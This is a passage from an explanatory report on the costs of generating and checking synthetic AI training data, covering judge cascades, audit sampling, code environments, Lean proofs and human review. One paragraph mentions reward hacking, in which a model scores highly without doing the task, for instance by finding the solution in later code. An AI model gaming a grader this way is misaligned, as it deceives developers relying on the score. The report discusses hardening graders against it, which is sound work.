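On the easier task, the program passes 320 of the 1,000 answers to the person, so s = 0.32 and checking costs 64 cents per candidate instead of $2. If the person never errs, the developer gets 285 right answers at $2.28 each and no wrong ones. On the harder task, only 68 answers reach the person, and each right one costs $7.74, compared with $100.50 if the person had read all 1,000. The program was a poor filter for the harder task on its own, but it is a very good first stage, although the person never sees the right answers it rejected.

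A second program could replace the person if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same price and error rates as the first program, and its errors were independent of the first program's, precision on the harder task would rise from 28% to 88%, while the cost per right answer would rise only from 58 to 61 cents.

Independent judges are hard to find, though. Iyengar studied eight judge models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio φ/ψ fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so the extra calls didn't help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.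 More votes help only where most judges reject the typical wrong answer.

Another kind of cascade keeps the first judge's high-confidence verdicts and passes the remaining candidates to another judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used this method to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They prompted each judge several times with examples from different annotators, and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. They then used a few hundred human judgements to set each judge's confidence threshold so that its agreement with people would stay above a chosen level with high probability.

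With a target of 80% agreement on chatbot conversations, the cascade gave a verdict on 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper models supplied 88.1% of those verdicts. With a target of 90% on a set of summaries, it gave a verdict on only 55.7%, and the most expensive model supplied 43.5% of those verdicts. A developer can discard the undecided items, but the dataset then loses its most debatable cases.

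Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two newer models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, as the first stage of a cascade. Both work like classifiers, returning probabilities without writing any text. Across nine sets of human-rated material, ordinary judge models cost 16 to 357 times as much as these two. When the judge models assessed one criterion at a time, a cascade could match the best of them for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets with Jev first, and on six with the Decider first. When the judge models read all the criteria at once, which is cheaper, a cascade could do this on only four sets.

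The cascades added little accuracy. With the vendors' cheaper judge models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the judge models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. This kind of cascade therefore lowers v but improves precision only slightly.

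When the second stage is a human expert, the developer can also limit the errors in the finished dataset. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses a model's labels where the model is confident and an expert's where it is not. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) explains that the method uses a small number of expert labels to estimate how confident the model must be for its label to be used. The average error over the whole dataset then stays below a chosen level, with a probability that the developer also chooses. This limit still holds if the model is overconfident, but the expert then has to label more of the data.

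### Spreading the fixed cost

The term F/N covers one-time costs, such as writing tests or training a judge. If the program in the invented example had cost $100 to build, that would add 35 cents to the cost of each of the 285 right answers on the easier task, about nine times the running cost. With 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000, it would add about a third of a cent. On the harder task, 1,000 candidates yield only 19 right answers, so the program would add $5.26 to each.

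A developer who retrains or replaces the generator incurs part of F again, because φ and ψ must be remeasured on a fresh sample of labelled answers.

### Auditing a sample

A developer can also check only a random sample of the data. If an inspector finds no errors in 300 random items from a large batch, the developer can be 95% confident that the batch's error rate is below about 1%, because a batch with 1% errors would yield an error-free sample of that size only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit for n items without an error as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300.

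At $2 per item, this audit costs $600 whether the batch holds ten thousand examples or ten million. For a million examples, that is 0.06 cents each. But the audit removes only the bad items it finds in the sample, so a batch of ten million that passes could still contain close to 100,000 errors. A batch like the one kept on the easier task, with 11% wrong, would fail almost at once, and the developer would then have to pay for a better filter.

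The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every error. An inspector who misses half of them can only conclude that the true error rate is below about 2%. A random sample also gives little information about small parts of a dataset. If 2% of the examples are proofs, the sample of 300 will contain only about six.

Error rates estimated from small audits have wide margins of error. In the project with the five-round loop, people agreed with the automatic pipeline on 92% of 100 randomly chosen examples. If that were a simple random sample, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found few annotation projects that reported an error rate, and those that did gave a single number without a margin (*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*).

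Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The developer chooses one error rate that would be acceptable and another that would not, then calculates how many items to inspect and how many errors to tolerate before rejecting the batch. In one version, the inspector draws a small sample and takes a second only if the result is borderline. Acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with the same guarantees, because the developer learns only whether the batch passes. They assume that errors occur independently, but a generator may repeat one mistake in every solution to a problem. Drawing the sample by problem instead of by individual solution would reduce that difficulty.

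### Splitting a compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, more checking means fewer candidates. Most research on this trade-off is about answering questions rather than producing training data. Singhi and colleagues compared two ways of using the same amount of compute on 128 competition maths problems, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The first used all the compute to generate solutions and took the most common answer. The second generated fewer solutions and used a version of the same model, trained as a judge, to verify each one.

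The judge looked better than the vote when both had the same number of solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the compute used for verification, the judge needed eight times as much compute to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The judge helped more on hard problems. On a set from a more difficult competition, its success rate was almost twice the vote's, but it used 256 times as much compute.

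They also found that, with the judge, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, where C is the compute budget, and the best number of verifications per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer would therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and verify each about 2.5 times as often.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) also reports results that favour generation. Its experiment divided 10,000 tokens between writing, running and reviewing code on 15 hard programming tasks. The system solved 14 of the 15 when 80% or 50% of the tokens went to writing, and almost none when most went to review. The split also limited how much the model could write in one call, so some of those failures may have occurred because the model reached the limit before finishing the program.

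Iyengar's results count against any fixed rule for splitting a budget between generating answers and checking them. Spending everything on generation, with a single judge call per answer, was close to the best choice on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where extra calls helped. The rule from Singhi and colleagues did well on some tasks and lost about 12 points on another, though Iyengar had adapted it to a setting it wasn't designed for. Iyengar instead proposes labeling a small pilot sample, estimating p, φ and ψ for each kind of task, and using them to calculate the best split. In every setting tested, some version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight.

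The budget also has to be divided among problems of different difficulty. According to *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a developer who wants to solve as many problems as possible, and must fix the number of attempts in advance, should give fewer attempts to very easy and very hard problems than to those in between. Easy problems need few attempts, and attempts at the hardest are likely to fail anyway. The developer has to predict how hard each problem is, and the gain shrank as these predictions became less accurate.

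These results do not apply directly to training data, because a developer building a dataset can drop a problem when the verifier rejects every candidate answer, whereas a system that has to answer the question fails. A developer who wanted only as many correct examples as possible would spend the whole budget on the easiest problems, where each correct example costs least. The student model may already be able to solve those problems, so these examples can also be the least useful for training it.

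## What do automatic checks cost beside generation?

In the invented example, a check cost a tenth as much as an answer. Few developers publish the two costs separately, and those who do usually count only model calls, not the machines that run tests or the work of setting them up. Checking cost twice as much as generation in one project but only about a seventeenth as much in another.

### A judge that had to approve ten times

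Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl's benchmark of computer failures has one of the most detailed breakdowns of generation and checking costs. For each of its 90 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated an incident model, a simulator and a reference answer. The incident model is a structured description of a computer system and its failure, based on a real engineer's report. The simulator is a program that turns this description into a log of about 56,000 lines on average. A judge can use the reference answer to mark other models' summaries of the log. GPT-5.2 also did the checking, so the price per token was the same for generation and checking.

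| Stage | Generator: tokens read / written | Generator: cost | Verifier: tokens read / written | Verifier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident model | 11.5m / 8.3m | $130.61 | 44.7m / 14.4m | $249.37 |
| Simulator | 9.2m / 6.8m | $107.93 | 47.9m / 12.1m | $222.41 |
| Reference answer | 3.2m / 1.0m | $18.78 | 27.9m / 1.7m | $46.76 |
| Total | 23.8m / 16.1m | $257.32 | 120.5m / 28.1m | $518.54 |

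Each check cost about 9 cents and each proposal about 22 cents. But the verifier ran 5,935 times and the generator only 1,196 times, mainly because Iakovlev and colleagues accepted an item only after it passed ten checks in a row. For the 270 approved items, the final runs of ten passes alone took 2,700 checks. Requiring only one pass would have saved at least $200 on those final runs, and more on the revisions caused by late failures.

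Each check was also fairly expensive, because the verifier reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Reasoning made up about 95% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 29% for the generator. Iakovlev and colleagues expect a more efficient pipeline to increase the cost imbalance. Their generator rewrote the whole item after every correction. Editing only the faulty part would make generation cost less, while the checks would cost the same.

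To test the verifier, the researchers planted errors by hand in 50 accepted items of each kind, and it caught 98% of them. The 2% false acceptance rate is low, but it was measured on errors that people invented. The verifier may do worse on mistakes that the same model made when generating the data.

The whole pipeline cost $776, or $8.62 per task, not counting the programs that checked format and consistency or the people who screened the incident reports. That is affordable for a benchmark of 90 tasks, but at the same rates a training set of 100,000 tasks would cost $862,000, including $576,000 for checking.

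### A cheap filter that discards most of the data

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, spent far less on checking when they built ChartCF, a method for training models to read charts. They started with charts that short programs had drawn, each with a question and its answer. GPT-5 then changed each program just enough to change the answer, for instance by lowering a bar so that a different one became the highest. The student model trains on the two charts as a pair and learns to prefer the correct answer for the chart it is shown.

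Rewriting the code for 10,000 pairs cost $403.93. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then scored how alike the two charts in each pair looked, which cost $23.38 and brought the total to $427.31. The other automatic checks ran as follows:

- GPT-5 first judged whether a suitable change was possible, and rejected only 8 of 10,512 charts.
- A program parsed the new code. About 160 samples failed.
- The program then ran the code to draw the chart. About 832 failed.
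- GPT-5 got up to two more tries at each failure, after which only 84 samples had no valid pair.

Bao and colleagues give no cost for parsing and running the code, but an ordinary computer can draw a chart in very little time. These checks show only that the chart exists, not that the new answer is right. The evidence that the answers are right comes from people, who inspected 100 pairs and passed 98. The similarity score cost a seventeenth as much as generation, but that ratio does not show that checking the answers would have cost as little.

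The researchers used the score for a different purpose, to remove pairs that look almost identical, which can be too hard to learn from. They kept only the 40% of pairs that looked least alike, so the filter's cost includes generating the pairs it discarded. Generating 4,000 pairs and keeping them all would have cost about $162, or 4 cents per pair. Selecting 4,000 from 10,000 cost $427, or nearly 11 cents per pair kept.

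The extra money improved the results. A model from the Qwen2.5-VL family initially scored 61.4% on CharXiv, a test based on charts from scientific papers. It scored 67.1% after training on all 10,000 pairs and 68.9% after training on only the selected 4,000.

### Code: running the tests and building somewhere to run them

Software tasks look ideal for cheap checking, since a program can run the tests and report the result. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a widely used method for producing such tasks in bulk, and Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, estimate what its data costs. The method starts with a repository, meaning the files of one software project, whose tests all pass. It then has four steps:

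1. A program or a model inserts a bug, and the developer keeps the bug if it makes some tests fail.
2. A model writes an issue, which describes the problem as a user might report it.
3. A teacher model receives the issue and works as an agent in the repository, reading files, editing code and running commands until it submits a fix.
4. The tests run again, and the developer keeps the trajectory if they now pass.

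Shen and colleagues estimate that each trajectory costs about 52 cents, based on the prices of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the lengths of 100 real trajectories, rescaled to a common limit. Solving the task costs 41 cents and writing the issue costs 5. The remaining 6 cents pay for training the student on the result, so the data itself costs about 47 cents.

More than half the cost of solving comes from rereading the conversation. An average trajectory takes 35 calls to the model, and each call includes the whole conversation so far. The teacher writes only about 7,700 tokens but rereads about 749,000. The rereading costs 22 cents, even though the provider charges a tenth of the usual input price for repeated text. Comparing only the tokens a model writes would badly understate the cost of generating agent data.

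The estimate leaves out the cost of inserting bugs and running tests. It is also per attempt, so if the teacher fixed half the bugs, each successful trajectory would cost about 93 cents before any checking.

Machine time for the tests probably adds little in most cases. If a test suite takes ten minutes on a machine that rents for 20 cents an hour, two runs, one to check the bug and one to check the fix, add about 7 cents to the 47. With a one-minute suite, they add less than a cent. Delay can matter more than the rent, because in reinforcement learning the next training step may have to wait for the slowest test. Shen and colleagues complain that running tests requires complex infrastructure and slows experiments, and their own method trains on trajectories without running tests at all.

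Building the environment is usually more work. Before any test can run, somebody has to assemble a working copy of the project with the right version of the programming language, compatible versions of every library, and sometimes a database or another service. Old projects may depend on software that has since changed or disappeared. If the setup is wrong, good code fails its tests and the verifier rejects it. The environment also has to stay the same, so Li and colleagues treat the time limit and package versions as part of each training example that uses tools.

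SWE-smith reduces the setup cost per task by sharing one environment among all tasks from the same repository. Its 50,000 tasks come from 128 Python repositories, so each environment serves about 390 tasks on average. If an environment cost $100 to set up, each task's share would be about 26 cents. Drawing so many tasks from only 128 repositories limits their variety.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes the more expensive alternative, in which every task has its own container image, a packaged copy of the software needed to run it. Each task also has a problem statement and two sets of tests. One set fails before the fix and should pass afterwards, while the other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, to show that the fix broke nothing else. AI agents explore the repositories and build all of this, which replaces much of the manual setup but adds the expense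 of more model calls.

Automation can greatly reduce the price. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a practitioner's survey of environments, cites a cost of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, a system in which coding agents write new environments. *WitnessGym* (2026) reports a total of about $16,500 for 1,300 buggy versions of six real Java projects. This includes inserting and disguising the bugs, recording and replaying program runs, confirming that each bug can be triggered, and all failed attempts. About 63% of candidates passed, so the cost was roughly $8 per candidate and $12.70 per accepted case. The total does not separate generation from checking, but the cost per accepted case is far above the 47 cents for a SWE-smith trajectory, a figure that leaves out most of this work.

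### What developers pay for environments and tasks

AI companies also buy environments and tasks from outside suppliers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though complex software tasks rarely cost as much as $20,000.

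The surrounding environment can cost much more. According to the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the website replica would add $100 per task and the Slack replica $1,500. Developers can also reuse replicas for later models, which lowers the cost per training run.

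These are market prices, so they include the supplier's profit, and a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. They also cover generation as well as checking, because both use the same environment. For example, an agent needs a spreadsheet program to make a spreadsheet before anyone can grade it. Any division of the price between the two is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

Suppliers put a lot of work into the grader itself. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code. One founder said that making a grader resistant to this takes many rounds of revision.

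Tasks must also be hard but not impossible, and several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer can check this only by generating the attempts, as with the prompts for Olmo 3.

Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each of those attempts costs about $1.50, based on a price of $15 per million output tokens for the model Grok 4 and about 100,000 tokens per attempt. Testing the difficulty of one task with 64 to 128 attempts would then cost $96 to $192.

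Mechanize expected attempts to become about five times as long within a year, raising the compute spent on training to a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain quote Mechanize's estimate as about $2,400, which would pay for 320 attempts at $7.50 each. A task that cost $200 would add 63 cents to each attempt, and one that cost $2,000 would add $6.25. At the upper end of the market, the task would cost nearly as much as the generation it supports, even if running the grader cost nothing.

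Mechanize concludes that developers who buy cheap, poor tasks waste the more expensive compute they spend training on them. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it bases its figures on the selling price of a model's output, which may be well above what a developer pays to run its own model. But the reasoning is sound where compute costs more than the task. A faulty grader spoils every attempt it scores, so saving a few hundred dollars on it makes little sense if the attempts cost thousands.

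### Formal proofs

Checking a formal proof takes almost no work compared with producing it. Lean's core program, the kernel, can check a short proof in seconds on an ordinary computer, without a judge model. The hard part is stating the problem in Lean's language and then finding a proof detailed enough for the kernel to check.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement matches the original problem. If a model translating a problem mistakenly assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of whatever the problem asks, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Somebody therefore has to compare the translation with the original, and that comparison lacks the certainty of Lean's proof check.

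A mistranslation matters less when the aim is to train a model to write proofs. It often produces a different but usable problem, and a correct proof of that problem is still a correct example. This helps explain how AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, could learn from millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean. Contradictory or trivial problems would still waste training compute, so developers have reason to filter them out.

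The effort of formalising is easiest to see in very large projects. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes formalising the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. Human mathematicians had needed about 15,000 pages to prove it. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, nearly 2,900 for each original page. The kernel checked every step, and the work exposed a problem in one published argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided that problem by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

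Checking very large proofs takes noticeable resources, even in Lean. Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days on a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped to build. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can use the theorem without rechecking the proof. This sped up Lean and reduced its use of computing resources, which Anthropic credits for part of the project's success.

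Some of the work of formalising only has to be done once, because later proofs can build on earlier ones. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* translates a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. Anyone formalising a result in that field can now import those definitions and theorems. A developer producing training problems in a field without such a library would first have to build the missing parts.

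### Pre-training text

Pre-training data has no answer key, and there is so much of it that a check costing a fraction of a cent can be too expensive. DatologyAI's 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text would make 6.5 billion documents if each had 1,000 tokens. Bao and colleagues paid about 0.23 cents for each similarity score. At that price, scoring every document once would cost about $15 million.

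Developers therefore rely on small classifiers. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a classifier with 100 million parameters would need about 1.3 billion trillion operations to read all 6.5 trillion tokens. If a rented chip sustained 200 trillion operations a second, that would take about 1,800 chip-hours. Shen and colleagues assume $2 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip, so the total would be about $3,600. A judge with 70 billion parameters would need 700 times as much arithmetic just to read the text, which would cost about $2.5 million, and more if it wrote out its reasoning.

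As with Weaver, a developer can train the small model to imitate a large model's scores, using a sample of pages. Labelling 500,000 pages at 0.23 cents each would cost about $1,200. This is a fixed cost, so it adds almost nothing per document when the classifier is run on billions of them.

Putting the check before the generator also saves compute, because the generator doesn't have to rephrase rejected pages. Niklaus and colleagues did this with their classifier for educational quality.

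Suppose the classifier has 100 million parameters and passes one page in ten to a generator with 7 billion. For each page the generator reads and rewrites at about the same length, the classifier reads ten, but it does only about a fourteenth as much arithmetic. However, the classifier checks only the source page, so it cannot catch a false statement that the generator adds. A second pass over the rephrased text would also take little compute, but it would not check the facts.

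### The costs side by side

The table below converts the published totals to costs per item where possible. The items differ greatly in size, so generation and checking are best compared within each row.

| Case | Generation | Checking | Fixed cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer failure benchmark, per task | $2.86 | $5.76 for the judge model | Collecting and screening reports: no figure | Iakovlev and colleagues |
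| Chart pairs, per pair generated | 4.0 cents | 0.2 cents for similarity; no figure for running the code | Human inspection of 100 pairs: no figure | Bao and colleagues |
| SWE-smith, per trajectory | 47 cents, including the issue but not the bug | Test runs: no figure | Building environments: no figure | Shen and colleagues |
| Buggy Java programs, per accepted case | $12.70, including checking | Included in generation | No separate figure | *WitnessGym* |
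| Purchased reinforcement learning tasks, per task | About $2,400 in training compute, by Mechanize's estimate | Running the grader: no figure | $200–$2,000 for the task; about $20,000 for a website shared by many tasks | Barber and Denain |
| Classification of finite simple groups, whole project | Dozens of agents for 24 days | Running Lean: no figure | Staff time: no figure | Axiom |

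## What does it cost when people do the checking?

Automatic checks leave some questions to people, such as whether a statement in Lean matches the original problem. According to Transformer, having people filter generated data takes more labour than training on it unfiltered, but is "far more efficient" than having them write new data. The article gives no timings. Reviewing an example usually takes less time than writing one, but the saving can disappear when many examples fail.

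### Doing a professional task and reviewing it

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn pieces of their real work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Models attempted the same tasks, and other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the professionals' without being told which came from a person.

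The experts took an average of 404 minutes to do each of 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's version. At median US wages for each occupation, the work cost $361 and the review $86, about a quarter as much.

The two times were measured differently. The professionals estimated how long their work took, and other experts checked those estimates, while software recorded the review times. The reviewers were also ranking finished products against each other, including a human expert's version. Someone checking a single training example would have no such comparison and might need to trace every figure to its source.

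Whether a quarter of the cost is cheap enough depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose an expert reviews the model's version and does the task from scratch if it is not good enough. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the share of model outputs that reviewers rated better than the human version. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

This is less than H only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for the GDPval averages. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the savings for four OpenAI models. In the table below, a figure under 1 means using the model took longer or cost more than leaving the task to the expert.

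| Model | Success rate (w) | Speed gain with no review | Speed gain, one try | Cost gain, one try | Cost gain, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but with review and rework the average task still took about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for experts working alone. With GPT-4o, it took about 464 minutes.

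In the last column, the expert keeps requesting new versions until one succeeds, much as a developer building a dataset would. Dividing the cost of one attempt and one review by w gives about $222 per accepted item for GPT-5 and $689 for GPT-4o, compared with $361 for an item that an expert produces by hand. Checking is therefore cheaper than writing with GPT-5 but not with GPT-4o, although the review takes the same time for both.

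Beating an experienced professional is a demanding standard, however. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of these failures as bad or catastrophic. Someone content with acceptable work would have to redo at most 18% of the tasks and would spend an average of about 185 minutes per task, less than half the time it takes by hand. But this calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses, and the experts rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic.

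GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a stronger model would succeed more often. But even if every output were good, an expert who still spent 109 minutes checking each one would finish the work at most 3.7 times as fast as by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewers to get quicker as they get used to a task, which would raise that limit somewhat.

One review may not be enough, because the experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. If each output needed two reviews and the same share passed, an accepted GPT-5 output would cost about $443, more than the $361 for unreviewed human work. With two reviews, the human work would cost $533.

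### Short examples at 12 cents a review

Much training data consists of items far shorter than these. *WANLI* (2022), by Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, was an early project that combined machine writing with human review. Each example has two short texts and a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, if 1 percent of the seats were vacant, it follows that 99 percent were occupied.

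Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write about 372,000 usable pairs for $678, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Programs removed copies and other obvious failures, then selected the half of the remaining pairs that seemed most likely to challenge the student model. The team sent 118,724 pairs to crowd workers. Two workers independently reviewed and labeled each pair, and could also revise or discard it. At 12 cents per review, this cost about $28,500, or 42 times as much as generation. The finished set has 107,885 examples, so each one cost about 27 cents, nearly all of it for human work.

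The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per review. Few people could write a good pair of sentences in that time, so reviewing was probably faster than writing. However, Liu and colleagues did not time anyone writing pairs from scratch.

The workers labelled the pairs as well as checking them. GPT-3 had imitated examples divided evenly among the three labels, but the workers labelled only 15% of its pairs as contradictions. Many of the labels GPT-3 was supposed to illustrate were therefore wrong, so the 12 cents also paid for producing an essential part of each example.

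Only 3.54% of the final examples contain a worker's revision, partly because Liu and colleagues accepted a revision only when both workers had revised the pair. In trials, workers who revised freely had often brought back the stock patterns that make human-written datasets too easy. Liu and colleagues used a model mainly to avoid those patterns, since people reliably write correct examples but tend to reuse a few formulas.

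A small language model trained on WANLI did better on all eight outside tests than one trained on an earlier crowdsourced dataset four times as large. Liu and colleagues could not afford to repeat the project with individual steps removed, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from human review.

More review would not have settled every label. Two of the researchers labelled 80 pairs on which the workers had disagreed, and they gave the same label only 49% of the time. Many of the pairs were ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether crime that has fallen by "almost half" has fallen by half. Liu and colleagues decided against paying for a third opinion.

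### The price of a reviewer's hour

The wages in the GDPval calculation work out to roughly $50 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the cost of people as experienced as theirs. The WANLI workers earned a little under half the $50 rate in 2021, for a task that required training but no professional background.

Review time per item varies far more than reviewers' hourly pay. A GDPval review took about 340 times as long as a WANLI review, but an hour of the reviewer's time cost only about twice as much. A developer can therefore save more on human checking by shortening reviews than by finding cheaper reviewers.

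### What a five-minute limit misses

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models, shows the risk of short reviews. People wrote the questions, so this is not synthetic data, but the organisers faced the same difficulty as a developer with many expert-level examples to check. Under the review rules, reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

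Such a rule saves a lot of money. At the GDPval reviewers' average wage of about $47 an hour, paying one reviewer to spend five minutes on each of 2,500 questions would cost about $10,000. Spending an hour on each would cost about $118,000.

FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, later audited the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues themselves estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the stored answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counts against an answer.

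Besides the time limit, the difficulty test was probably another cause. The organisers accepted questions only if leading models failed to answer them, and if the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models solve 90% of the other 950. The test then leaves 95 sound questions and almost all of the 50 flawed ones, so about a third of the questions that reach the reviewers have wrong keys. Developers who keep only the prompts that are hard for their model concentrate errors in the same way, so their reviewers need more time than usual.

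Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the whole exam. Outside experts assessed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed without changes. For flawed questions that seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the Alibaba team settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 whose validity was uncertain.

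The defects include missing assumptions and faulty notation, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The researchers were also cautious about fields in which experts could not easily settle a dispute. But the errors were serious enough to change test results. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

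### Will human checking become the bottleneck?

In the GDPval calculation, GPT-5's attempt cost less than a dollar and the review cost $86. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this kind of imbalance will grow throughout the economy, until people's capacity to verify work limits how much of AI's output anyone can safely use. Their model gives each task two costs, which in words are:

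cost to automate = complexity of the task / (compute × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

The cost of producing data keeps falling as compute and knowledge grow, but the cost of having people check it depends on their time and on experience that takes years to build. An error may show within milliseconds if a program fails to compile, or only after years if the decision was to invest in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count that whole period as part of the cost of checking, even if the reading takes an hour, because the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome. Experience makes reviewers faster, but if wages rise more steeply than experience, the best reviewers still cost more per check.

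They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. If AI takes over junior work, fewer people will gain the experience that reviewing requires. Experts who correct a model's output are also producing data that can later be used to automate their own jobs.

The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate either cost from data. It also depends on their definition of verification, which excludes any check a machine can carry out, such as a unit test, and counts it as part of execution. Verification then covers only the checking that still needs a person, so it is not surprising that its cost stays high. A developer pays for both kinds of checking. If programs took over nine-tenths of the checking at almost no cost, the total bill would fall sharply even if a reviewer's hourly rate doubled.

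The long delays matter less for most training data too. A maths solution is right or wrong from the moment it is written, and a developer rarely has to vouch for a single example for years. The model fits better where an example's truth depends on a distant outcome, as with medical advice or a business plan.

The strongest reply to Catalini and colleagues is that models will do much of the remaining checking too. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) suggests that language models may be relatively better at judging work than at producing it. It recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, such as a list of small questions that a separate model can check one at a time. If this works, verification will also get cheaper as compute grows. Cunningham presents this as a prediction and offers no measurements.

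Catalini and colleagues allow for machine checking in their model by setting the cost to verify at the human's or the machine's, whichever is lower. But they object that a checker that shares the producer's blind spots makes more work look verified while errors continue to pass. Iyengar's judge models often accepted the same wrong answers, which shows that such overlap is a real problem.

*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) calls the use of a second model circular when checking is almost as hard as solving. In one of its examples, a model has to find a particular number in each of a million PDF files, and a person could check an answer only by opening the file and finding the number again. This objection is too strong, because comparing two models' answers would catch most of the errors if their mistakes were independent. If each model misread 10% of the files, both would be wrong on only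 1%, and they would seldom give the same wrong number. The comparison would roughly double the compute, and it would catch fewer errors if the same difficult files misled both models.

GDPval provides some evidence on whether a model can replace an expert reviewer. An automatic grader trained for the project agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 71%. That is impressive for a much faster and cheaper grader, but agreement measures shared preferences and gives little evidence about errors that both the grader and the experts would overlook. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

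For now, models seem most useful for helping people choose which items to check. Zhai and colleagues used the models' repeated attempts to flag questions where they strongly disagreed with the answer key, then left the decision to experts. This method misses errors on which the models and the key agree, so a developer who relies on it also needs people to review a random sample. At the GDPval price of $86 per review, a sample of 300 would cost $25,800, compared with $86 million for expert review of every item in a dataset of a million.

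## What errors do cheap checks let through?

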